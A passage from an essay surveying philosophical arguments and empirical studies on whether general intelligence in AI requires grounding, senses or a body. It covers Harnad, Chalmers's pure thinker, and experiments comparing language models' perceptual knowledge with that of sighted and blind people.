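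A better reply is that a system might be connected to horses through other people. Most of us have never met Barack Obama, but we can think about him because people who have met him talk and write about him. Chalmers suggests that a system that only exchanges text could refer to him in the same way. *Understanding AI* (2024) treats grounding as a matter of degree, distinguishes functional, social and causal kinds, and concludes that language models already have an elementary form of it.

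Harnad disagrees, because he thinks grounding has to be in the learner's own head, built up from direct experience. He argues that the people who wrote the dictionary had seen horses, yet the dictionary understands nothing. This is a fair objection to the view that a causal chain from horses to the text is enough by itself. But a dictionary can't do anything with its definitions, whereas a language model can answer a question about horses that nobody has asked before.

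Harnad presents his 2024 argument as a conversation with GPT-4, and he admits that nobody, himself included, can explain how it performs so well without grounding. In 1991 he suspected that a machine would need robotic abilities to converse like a person. In a March 2025 experiment described by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. This is evidence against Harnad's suspicion but doesn't refute it, because he had in mind a test lasting a lifetime.

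He also thinks the model lacks the feeling of understanding a sentence. If it lacked only that feeling, no test of ability could detect the difference, and the lack would not affect whether the model met a definition of AGI that lists abilities.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) reports Harnad's objection that training a model on images only replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image one, because the model receives the images as encoded statistics. This seems too strict, since the eye also converts light into electrical signals before the brain receives any of it. A more plausible objection is that the model didn't learn by trial and error, as a person does when they mistake a mule for a horse and are corrected.

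The argument mostly supports the claim that a mind needs senses to acquire understanding, rather than to keep it. A woman who goes blind at forty still knows what horses look like. Harnad thinks the ability to recognise horses remains part of understanding the word "horse", but he allows that some of these abilities could be innate. If so, engineers could presumably copy them into a machine that had never sensed anything.

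### Concepts borrowed from the body

People talk about grasping ideas, prices going up and deadlines approaching. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson think such phrases show how the mind builds abstract concepts. As Bakshi summarises their view, we model understanding on grasping objects, time on movement through space, and "more" on a pile getting higher. A system trained only on text has never handled objects or moved through space, so on this view it would lack the experience from which people build these concepts.

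Even if a concept came from bodily experience, understanding it now may not require that experience. The word "muscle" comes from the Latin for "little mouse", but a surgeon can know all about muscles without ever having seen a mouse. People who lack the relevant bodily experience also seem to understand such concepts. Children with spinal muscular atrophy who have never walked generally have normal verbal comprehension, and people born without arms understand what it is to grasp a cup. If these concepts do come from bodily experience, much of that experience must be replaceable.

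Chalmers distinguishes a weak thesis, that *some* concepts consist partly of sensory experience, from a strong one, that *all* of them do. It's easy to believe that the concept "red" is partly sensory but much harder to believe that "two" is, and he judges that research on people strongly favours a non-sensory account of mathematical concepts. Lawrence Barsalou, a psychologist who defends the strong thesis for humans, allows that an AI might have concepts with no sensory basis.

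Some separate evidence suggests that people need bodily signals to *use* their intelligence. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with brain damage who could still reason logically but no longer received the bodily signals that normally influence choices. Bakshi reports that their decisions were systematically worse. Perhaps people rely on gut feelings to judge which considerations matter. A machine would also need some way to judge this, but it's not obvious that it would need bodily signals to do it.

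The argument from human concepts explains fairly well how people acquire them, and for words like "red" or "dizzy" the experience may well be part of the concept. But the argument gives little reason to think that every general intelligence would have to start the same way.

### The only examples we have

In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which draws on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for generally intelligent agents. They offer three reasons. First, the only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. Second, many animals are intelligent if intelligence means adaptive behaviour that helps an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. Third, the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of people.

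None of these reasons comes very close to showing that thinking requires senses or a body. The agreed examples of intelligence all have bodies, but they are also all made of living cells, and few AI researchers conclude that AGI must be. Relying on agreed examples also leaves out language models, whose intelligence is what is in dispute. Defining intelligence in terms of survival and reproduction comes close to assuming the conclusion, because organisms do both with their bodies. It is also an odd definition, since people who never have children are no less intelligent for it. Evolutionary continuity is good evidence about how human intelligence arose, but it provides little evidence about other ways intelligence could arise.

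Fellous and colleagues count a simulated body as a body if the system is autonomous, senses and acts on its surroundings, and keeps its identity over time. So even if their hypothesis is right, AGI could develop inside a physics simulator without ever controlling a robot.

Their more interesting argument is that an agent that explores a complex environment, changes it and suffers the consequences gets the experience it needs to understand it. This is a claim about how an agent acquires understanding, and researchers can test it. They add that embodiment may be key to moving from *simulated* general intelligence, which language models may already show, to *actual* general intelligence. It's hard to know what the difference would be. Unlike a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, a simulated calculation produces a real answer, and solving problems seems more like calculation.

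In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) argue that perception and action can't be separated. They want AI researchers to adopt the "enactive" view that seeing is a skill of exploring. You learn how a thing looks by moving your eyes and head, and how it feels by running your hand over it. If that's right, Hendrycks and colleagues were wrong to include vision in their definition and leave out movement, because the two are parts of one ability.

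But people can see much without moving. Volunteers in the visual suppression experiments could tell which way the stripes moved in a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to look around. They had already spent their lives looking around, though, so movement may well be necessary for learning to see, even if it plays no part in some later seeing.

Rafiee and Sutton also distinguish predicting from intervening. A system that has watched enough traffic lights can predict that red follows yellow. If a light gets stuck, that knowledge won't help the system stop the traffic or find the fault. This is a good objection to learning only by watching, but it doesn't show that the learner needs a body. A program connected to the traffic network could switch the lights itself and see what happens.

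### The floating man and the pure thinker

The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created all at once, fully grown, floating in the air. His eyes are covered, he can't feel a breeze, and his limbs are spread apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would obviously know that he existed, although he wouldn't know that he had arms or legs, or that there was anything around him.

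On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Chalmers considers what the story shows about thinking. The man thinks about himself while sensing nothing, so thinking doesn't seem to require using one's senses at the time. This result is modest, because the man still has eyes and might feel the position of his limbs even if they don't touch. He also starts with a complete adult brain, and a newborn floating in the same way might never begin to think.

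Chalmers therefore proposes a more extreme case, which he calls a pure thinker. It can think, but it has never had the capacity to sense and has no mental imagery either. His argument that such a thing is possible has four steps:

1. We can coherently imagine a system without senses that thinks about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.
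2. If we can coherently imagine something, it is possible, unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. No current theory of the mind supplies such a reason.
4. So something could think without ever having been able to sense.

The third step needs the most argument. Some philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's surroundings, as when "water" means H₂O because that is the stuff in our rivers. Others hold that thinking extends into notebooks and other tools, or that it involves the body or movement. Chalmers replies to each view that *some* thought plausibly depends on these things, but that a pure thinker would be impossible only if *all* thought did, and that the evidence for this is poor.

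On his account, a pure thinker's thoughts could be about something because some concepts get their content mainly from the role they play in reasoning. For example, a thinker has the concept "and" if it concludes "A and B" from A together with B, and concludes A from "A and B", regardless of what it has seen. "Cause" might work in a similar way. Someone who accepts that one event causes another will usually expect that preventing the first would have prevented the second, and a mind could reason by that rule without having watched anything happen. A pure thinker could then wonder whether something outside it causes its thoughts. If it could observe its own thinking, it could look for patterns there and form theories about what produces them.

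Many thoughts would be impossible for a pure thinker, which has no senses or body. It couldn't fully understand "red", "loud" or "painful", or what dancing is like. Its idea of space would be purely mathematical. It could think of "whatever causes this thought", but not of Obama or water as such, since nothing would connect it to them. Chalmers calls pure thinkers "structuralist" because they grasp how things relate to one another without knowing what the things are like.

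This reduces the conflict with Harnad, who applies his argument only to words that refer to things. He says you can point to a cat, but not to an "if". He and Chalmers could agree that a pure thinker understands "if" but not "cat". They would still disagree about a pure thinker that can also exchange text with people. Chalmers thinks it could learn history and science from what people told it, and refer to cats and to Obama, though it would still have only a partial grasp of "red".

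The argument depends on its second step, which many philosophers doubt. Someone ignorant of chemistry, for example, can imagine water without hydrogen, but there is no such thing. Chalmers accepts that thought could turn out to have a hidden nature that ties it to sensing, and says his case is far from conclusive. Even so, the burden of proof now seems to lie with those who say thinking without senses is impossible, since they need to identify what a system lacks when it proves a theorem.

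However, a pure thinker wouldn't necessarily have *general* intelligence. One that knew only arithmetic would have very narrow intelligence. The argument counts against making the senses part of thinking itself, but it doesn't show how a machine could acquire its concepts. Chalmers thinks a human born without any senses would very likely never learn to think.

He also considers whether senses would help a system that can already think. Suppose someone converts every image in a multimodal model's training data into text and trains a text-only model on the result. He expects that a sufficiently powerful text-only model would answer questions in text about as well as the multimodal one, because it would have the same information. He is tentatively inclined to say that such a model would also have a sort of sense. Both models receive strings of numbers, and it's not clear why processing numbers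 from an image file should count as seeing if processing a text version of the same file doesn't.

### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) agree with Harnad that intelligence requires grounding but argue that it doesn't require a body. They extract four properties from five established definitions of intelligence and say that anything with all four would satisfy every definition. They then ask what each property requires.

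| Property | Does it need grounding? | Why it doesn't need a body |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, because symbols alone don't make one state of the world better than another | A goal can concern a digital environment |
| Prediction | No, because language models predict text extremely well from statistics | Text is enough |
| Understanding causes | Yes, because the agent has to act and see what changes | The environment needs consistent rules but can be digital |
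| Learning from experience | Yes, because the agent needs feedback on which results are good | Programs have learned chess and Go by trial and error |

They conclude that embodiment isn't necessary for intelligence but grounding is. The claim about embodiment follows if the table is right. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and something without a body can have all four, then intelligence doesn't need a body.

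The second half doesn't follow as easily, because showing that four properties are enough for intelligence doesn't show that each is necessary. An intelligent system might lack the ones that need grounding. Ma and Narayanan reply that prediction alone wouldn't satisfy any of their five definitions. But many people would still call a system intelligent if it answered every question correctly and had no motivation.

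Their idea of grounding is also much broader than Harnad's. They mean a consistent connection between symbols and something outside them, which for a program that edits files can be the files themselves. They take no position on whether text alone can provide grounding, so their argument doesn't settle whether a text-only model could be intelligent. It does suggest that the model should be able to act on something and get feedback.

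They illustrate this with an agent that operates on the internet and must earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It can write and sell software, compare which of its methods pays best and change its plans. A cooperative human transfers money and gets the agent past checks that keep out bots, but does only what the agent says, like the person wearing the camera in the coffee test.

Ma and Narayanan concede that, at least in practice, a body may be necessary for physical intuition, such as a feel for how a stack of plates will fall. They answer that intelligence doesn't require this intuition, because an agent in a digital world has no use for it. That's reasonable for intelligence in general, but AGI has to match people, who do have physical intuition, so the argument doesn't show that AGI can do without a body.

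They also expect the first intelligent AI to have a body, because a rich enough digital environment is so difficult to build. That now seems to concede too much, at least for abstract reasoning, because GPT-6 Astra has no body and is extremely good at hard mathematics.

### Is language enough?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas counts the first large language models as AGI because he thinks mastering language brings general ability with it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023), he and Peter Norvig compared those models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, but it could run any kind of program.

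Musser reports that he now describes language as an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase is modeled on a term from computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a class if a solution to it could be used to solve every other problem in the class. By analogy, a system that mastered language would have what it needs for every other ability involved in general intelligence.

People can reason without language. Musser notes that those who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. This is an obvious objection to the claim that a system that masters language will also learn to reason, but both could be true. Agüera y Arcas adds that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

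In computer science, calling a problem "complete" for a class requires a proof that every problem in the class can be converted into it. Nobody has proved this about language and human abilities. Legal questions are easy to convert into text. A cyclist's movements could also be written down, as the angle of every joint fifty times a second, but hardly anyone does this, so a model trained on what people write would have very little data on the movements needed to ride a bicycle. Language may be complete for the things people put into words, which include most of what happens in an office but less of what happens in a kitchen.

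If the argument is right, a model doesn't need eyes or hands to learn to reason about a very wide range of subjects. But that wouldn't settle whether a general intelligence should also be able to see and move.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 four researchers from philosophy, linguistics and computer science claimed in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common informal definition, in which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. As Erika Johnson explains, the researchers describe three levels of evidence, which are ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad mathematics, and revolutionary discovery. They hold that language models have reached the first two levels and that few people ever reach the third.

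*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, includes a full answer to the objection that AI models have no bodies. According to this answer, the objection reflects a bias towards humans that people apply only to AI. We would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and spoke to us by radio, and we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. An entity that could answer any question accurately would seem profoundly intelligent even if it never moved. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. The answer's conclusion is that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence.

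Hawking, who could still see and hear after he fell ill, shows that a person can keep and use great intelligence with very little movement. But he had walked, talked and handled objects for about twenty years before his illness, so his case doesn't show that anyone could acquire it that way. The children with spinal muscular atrophy are better evidence on that point, though most of them could use their hands to some extent. Neither case is evidence about a system that can't see or hear.

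The alien and brain-in-a-vat examples rely on the reader's intuitions. If an alien sent us brilliant messages, we would certainly call it intelligent, but we would probably also assume that it had a body or once did.

Two commenters on Daily Nous criticise the answer directly. Will Conner objects that critics who require a body don't usually mean a *human* body, since many of them call octopuses intelligent. He says they care about getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it. This is a better version of the objection, but Ma and Narayanan's internet agent would meet that requirement without a body, and so would many of the AI agents that already write and test software.

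Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by what humans can do, so they can't dismiss a human ability as irrelevant by calling its inclusion biased towards humans. If controlling one's hands is a cognitive task, it belongs on their list. They could reply that they required only "almost all" such tasks, so a system could fail at movement and still qualify if movement made up a small enough part of the whole. They would need some way to count the tasks to make this argument, which is different from arguing that motor ability is separable.

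The best-known critics of the claim that AGI has arrived hardly mention bodies. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that good benchmark results don't establish the flexibility and reliability that AGI originally meant. They say that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and rely on people to set up and correct their work. They also play down AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics as rapid recombination of known techniques, a view that looks much less convincing since OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Putting the same model in a robot wouldn't answer any of these objections.

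Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we know language models produce their output by statistical prediction, so we don't need intelligence to explain it. By that reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disputes the assumption that a machine's behaviour is enough to show that it has a mind. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point on Daily Nous by imagining a gigantic table that lists a good answer to every possible typed question. The table would pass a conversation test without being intelligent. But a table could also list a movement for every possible sensor reading, so a robot test would have the same flaw.

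*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from talking about general intelligence to using the term AGI. That slip matters quite a lot when asking whether AGI needs a body. Their examples, including Hawking, make a reasonable case that something could be highly intelligent without moving, but Hawking's case doesn't show whether it would match the range of things people can do.

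### How well supported is the strong claim?

Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, assesses 23 proposed requirements for general intelligence, including grounding and embodiment. Bakshi finds grounding among the best supported, but accepts that researchers still dispute whether images and other modalities could supply it. Embodiment is more contested. Bakshi finds that several lines of evidence suggest human concepts depend on sensing and moving, but judges that the stronger claim, that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence".

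That verdict seems right, and is notable coming from someone sympathetic to the claim. But Bakshi set out to list only properties that *any* general intelligence would need, not ones that humans happen to have. If the evidence doesn't show that a body is necessary, embodiment shouldn't be on the list.

Some of the supporting arguments are weak too. One of Bakshi's relies on legal standing, which is a poor guide to intelligence, since in most countries even a clever ten-year-old can't sign a binding contract. Bakshi observes that the law assumes people have bodies, because a system nobody can touch can't be the victim of an assault, and that a system whose words don't refer to the real world couldn't be a witness or sign a contract.

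Bakshi instead defends the moderate claim that experience with a body gives a mind cognitive structures it can't get from language alone. This claim is about how a mind acquires those structures, and unlike the arguments about angels and floating men, it can be tested. A proponent has to name a structure, such as the arrangement of colours or the layout of a city, and check whether a model trained only on text has failed to learn it.

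## How much of the perceptual world can a model learn from text alone?

Colour similarity is a good test case, because a sighted child can see that orange is more like red than blue without being told. If a text-only model also places orange closer to red than to blue, it must have learned this from what people write.

### How researchers compare models with people

In most of these experiments, researchers collect ratings from people, such as how similar two colours look or how much one experiences a lemon by tasting it. They then collect a model's ratings of the same items and calculate how closely the two sets correlate. Many use a rank correlation, which depends only on how the ratings order the items.

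Older language models couldn't answer questions reliably, so researchers examined their internal representations of words. A language model represents a word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, while a colour can be specified with three. Representational similarity analysis handles this difference by comparing the distances between pairs of colours. With 18 colours there are 18 × 17 ÷ 2 = 153 pairs. For each pair, researchers calculate how similar the two colours are in the model and how similar they look to people, then correlate the two sets of similarities.

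*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if the concepts of a text-trained model and a grounded one do not measurably differ, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to those concepts. A difference is harder to interpret, because it could also come from the size of the model or the wording of the question.

### Colours, directions and sounds

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how language models represent 18 common colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. They tested BERT and two similar text-trained models, all tiny by today's standards. BERT's best correlation was .26, which on their measure means that it matches human vision about 63% of the time on which of two pairs of colours is more alike. Guessing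 would give 50%.

That is a modest result, but shuffling the colours made the correlations disappear, so it probably wasn't luck. Counting which words appear near each colour word gave a correlation of .17. Ordinary patterns of word use evidently contain some of the structure of colour, and a fairly simple model can find it.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could connect such a structure to something outside ordinary language. They showed GPT-3 a few examples, such as a grid of zeros with a single 1 in the top row, labelled "north". Then they tested it on directions that weren't among the examples, such as south and west if it had seen north and east. GPT-3's first answer was right 30% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing among the eight compass directions, and one of its first three answers was right 60%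 of the time. Smaller models did no better than guessing.

GPT-3 might have memorised grids like these from the web, so Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole compass. The examples now labelled east as north and turned the other directions to match. GPT-3 did almost as well, at 29%. When they assigned the labels at random, its score fell to 8%. It seems to have used the relations between the directions to work out the rest from the examples. They found a similar pattern with colour names and the numerical codes computers use for colours. This fits Harnad's idea that a learner who has grounded some words can learn others from them, although the grids and codes were themselves text.

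In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues extended the comparison to sound and taste. They gave three GPT models written descriptions of pairs of stimuli and asked how similar each pair was. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at .92 for pitch, .89 for loudness and for colour, .57 for consonants, .54 for taste and .42 for timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute). Two halves of the human group correlated with each other at only .46 on consonants, so the model's .57 is better than it looks.

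The models reproduced some quirks of human perception. They rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do. When GPT-4 named colours in Russian, it used separate words for light and dark blue, as Russian speakers do. But it overused turquoise, choosing it as the main name for 46 of 330 colours, compared with 15 for people.

However, the written descriptions contained some of the information needed for the ratings. The colours came as codes such as #FF0000, which means full red with no green or blue, so a model that understands the codes can calculate which colours are similar. When asked to explain its pitch ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and harmonic relations, which a person deaf from birth could learn from a book on music theory.

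### Are text models and image models becoming alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whether they are trained on text, images or anything else, because all of their data comes from the same world. If so, the modality a model learns from might not matter much.

Huh and colleagues tested whether vision models and language models agree on which things are similar, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, a vision model picks the ten most similar pictures, and a language model picks the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the share of matches between the two lists. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten. That is more than chance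 would produce, which is about 0.1 matches out of ten, but Huh and colleagues left open whether the overlap is strong.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that language models and vision models represent the world in the same way. The original test of that idea used only 1,024 pictures, so both models might match a photograph of a car to the only other car in the set. In a larger collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. With 15 million pictures, the overlap between one language model and one vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, fell much less.

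Text and image models still had similar broad categories, such as what counts as a car, but differed in the finer arrangement within and between those categories. Lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words did little to reduce the differences. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models, which are much better at reasoning, don't match vision models as closely as the earlier trend predicted, so their improved reasoning apparently didn't come from a more visual picture of the world.

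Similarity scores also call for caution because some of the similarity between models comes from their shared design, not from what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that untrained ones, filled with random numbers, were more alike (.864) than trained ones (.612).

The newest evidence better supports Huh and colleagues. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the vector in a model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The vectors from vision and language models mostly matched after a single rotation. The researchers then took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a multimodal model's internal representation of one region of an image. This changed the model's answer about which object was in that region.

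A representation learned entirely from text can stand in for the sight of an object. This is consistent with what Koepke and colleagues found, because naming an object mostly requires the broad categories on which they too found agreement.

Training on text also seems to prepare a model for sight. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), which draws on more than 100 controlled experiments, found that models trained on text need relatively little image data to do visual tasks. Their visual reasoning came mainly from training on code, mathematics and academic writing, and carried over to images. The paper treats perception as a separate component with different origins.

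### Smell, taste and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of models with people. It covers about 4,442 English words and 18 features of meaning. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, don't directly concern the senses or movement. Six concern sensing, including touch, smell and internal sensations such as hunger. The other five concern how much people use a particular part of the body, such as the hands or the mouth, when they experience what the word refers to.

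The human ratings came from two existing databases, with 829 and 3,500 raters. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The models kept producing disclaimers that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each word through a given sense.

A model shouldn't have to agree perfectly with people, who disagree among themselves. Xu and colleagues therefore checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

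| Type of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Agreement falls from the first row to the last, and every sensory and motor success was GPT-4's. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at .93 for pleasantness, .76 for touch and .66 for use of the hands and arms. A second analysis, which compared how the models and people arranged words relative to one another, also found the closest agreement on the features that weren't sensory or motor.

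Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results on movement. Motor concepts may depend more on having a body, or people may write about movement less. The second probably explains at least part of the problem. Recipe writers tell you to open the jar, but hardly any describe what your fingers do. If that is the reason, a model could improve by training on more detailed descriptions of movement, without having a body.

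### Did pictures make the difference?

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people associate with sight. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that GPT-4's correlation with people on the visual feature was .76, up from .27 for GPT-3.5. In the published version, a feature's relatedness to sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. Xu and colleagues think that learning from images probably helped, and that some of the benefit spread to related features such as touch.

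This is suggestive, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in much more than their exposure to images, and several other results fit the explanation badly. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved about as much on pitch and taste as on colour, which they attributed to better training on text. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings were more human than those of GPT-4o, a later model built to handle images and sound. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performs comparably to GPT-4. They take this as support for their main finding, but it means that images can't be necessary for doing as well as GPT-4 did.

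Being able to process images is not enough either. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images as input. Its ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −.08 with people's ratings, no better than chance.

Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on people's ratings of 2,358 words. On words held out for testing, the similarity between the model's arrangement of words and people's rose from .192 to .724. Training on Dutch ratings improved the model's English ratings, and training on sensory ratings alone somewhat improved its movement ratings.

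People's ratings of "lemon" contain no information about how noisy a shouter is, so the model must already have known most of what it needed to rate "shouter". Part of the gap that Xu and colleagues found was probably a failure to use that knowledge when giving ratings. The improvement was rather fragile, though, because training the model on similar information written as questions and answers hardly helped its ratings.

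Newer models haven't closed the gap with people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with language models, two experiments in which people had listed the properties of abstract concepts, often mentioning sensations, feelings and social situations. All 21 models tested fell well short of people, although the study found internal features related to the senses and social life in Google's Gemma models.

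### Imagery puzzles in words

Ratings show whether a model can report facts about perception, while imagery puzzles test whether it can construct a picture and work something out about it. In a classic example, you imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. Many psychologists thought people could solve such puzzles only by forming a mental picture.

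McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, used 60 puzzles of this kind, 48 of which they wrote themselves so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. On a scale up to 5, the average score was 2.85 for 100 people, 3.35 for GPT-5 and 3.65 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 dropped to 2.04 when it had to answer with minimal written reasoning. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored lower when it had to draw each step as an image.

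Words may be a good medium for solving problems about shapes, at least for a machine. People may also manage without mental images, since those who report having none do almost as well as others on imagery tasks, and many of them say they use verbal strategies.

But the study doesn't show that *learning* from text is enough, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had both trained on images. The cleaner comparison is between the open models Qwen 3, which is text-only, and Qwen 3 VL, which also takes in images. They scored 1.58 and 1.99, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and both did much worse than people. Perhaps they were too weak for training on images to make a difference.

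People do better than text models at some spatial tasks. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), people got 46.4% of the 90-degree mental rotation problems right, while the text models' scores ranged from 3.5% for GLM to 40.1% for Claude.

### What people born blind know about appearance

People who have been blind from birth are the closest human comparison to a text-only model, since they too learn about colour from other people. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 of them to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and to order them by size and height. The blind participants agreed substantially with sighted people on everything except colour.

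This is surprising, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known more about colour than about any other feature. They seem instead to have reasoned from the kind of animal. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is pink.

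Text-only models may learn about appearance differently from blind people. They have read far more descriptions than anyone could hear in a lifetime, and colour is among the things they reproduce best. They do worst on movement, which blind people know at first hand. A model's knowledge of appearance might therefore be better than a blind person's in some respects, even though the blind person has touch, hearing and a body.

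Neither can apply that knowledge to something in front of them. A woman born blind can know that navy is darker than sky blue and still be unable to pick the navy socks out of a drawer. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart just by looking. Huh and colleagues cite a 2011 study of children who gained sight after being blind from birth, and conclude that people can't do this immediately but learn it quickly. Knowing shapes by touch helped the children learn to see, but it wasn't enough on its own.

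The same distinction applies to colour in machines. A text-only model can explain how teal differs from turquoise, but it can't tell whether two unlabelled paint samples match. A colour-matching device in a paint shop can do that without any knowledge of colour. Under CHC theory, the model's explanation would count as acquired knowledge, while visual processing requires working with images. Even a text-only model that matched people perfectly on all 18 features in Xu's study would get zero for visual perception from Hendrycks and colleagues.

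The experiments do count against the idea that a system must have senses to learn how colours or notes are related.

### Text-only models are becoming rare

Most leading models now train on images as well as text, so their successes can't show what text alone can teach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for the effects of images inside such models. They averaged a model's internal states for text and for images, and took the difference as a direction, v. While the model answered questions that contained only text, they removed this direction from each internal state h:

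new h = h − (h · v)v

Removing this direction from Chameleon-7B cut its accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following directions in words, but raised its accuracy on purely logical expressions by 5.6 points. The model was evidently using something related to vision to keep track of positions, even with no image present. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-only model, lowered its accuracy on the directions task by only 2 points, so Chameleon's dependence seems to have come from training on images.

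By contrast, the text-only Qwen models on which Alibaba built its multimodal versions already showed a similar dependence, and training on images strengthened it. At least some of the spatial structure that seems to come from vision can therefore come from text.

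## When a model fails a visual or auditory test, is perception or reasoning at fault?

A model that gets a picture puzzle wrong may have misread the picture, or it may have read it correctly and reasoned badly. The score is the same either way. One way to find out which happened is to give the model the same puzzle in another form.

Take a puzzle made of small grids, each with nine cells that are all black except one. In the first example, a blue cell at the top left moves to the bottom left. In the second, a red cell at the top of the middle column moves to the bottom of that column. The last grid has a green cell at the top right, and the solver has to say what happens to it. People would normally see this puzzle as a set of pictures. Here it is in numbers, with 0 for black and 1, 2 and 3 for blue, red and green:

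| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 1 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 2 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 2 0 |
| Test | 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

The answer is 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 3. A model that solves the number version but fails the picture version can evidently work out the rule. If the test is meant to measure reasoning, the difficulty added by the picture is construct-irrelevant, and the picture score understates the model's reasoning. If the model fails both versions, the picture probably isn't the main problem.

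The two versions aren't perfectly equivalent. Someone looking at the pictures sees a cell fall, but someone reading the numbers might move the first row to the end. That works here but would go wrong if the middle row weren't empty.

### The same puzzles as numbers and as pictures

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a large collection of grid puzzles meant to test fluid intelligence. Almost everyone who has tested language models on ARC has given them the grids as numbers. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, also tried pictures, using an easier set of puzzles called ConceptARC. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did substantially worse than the text-only version.

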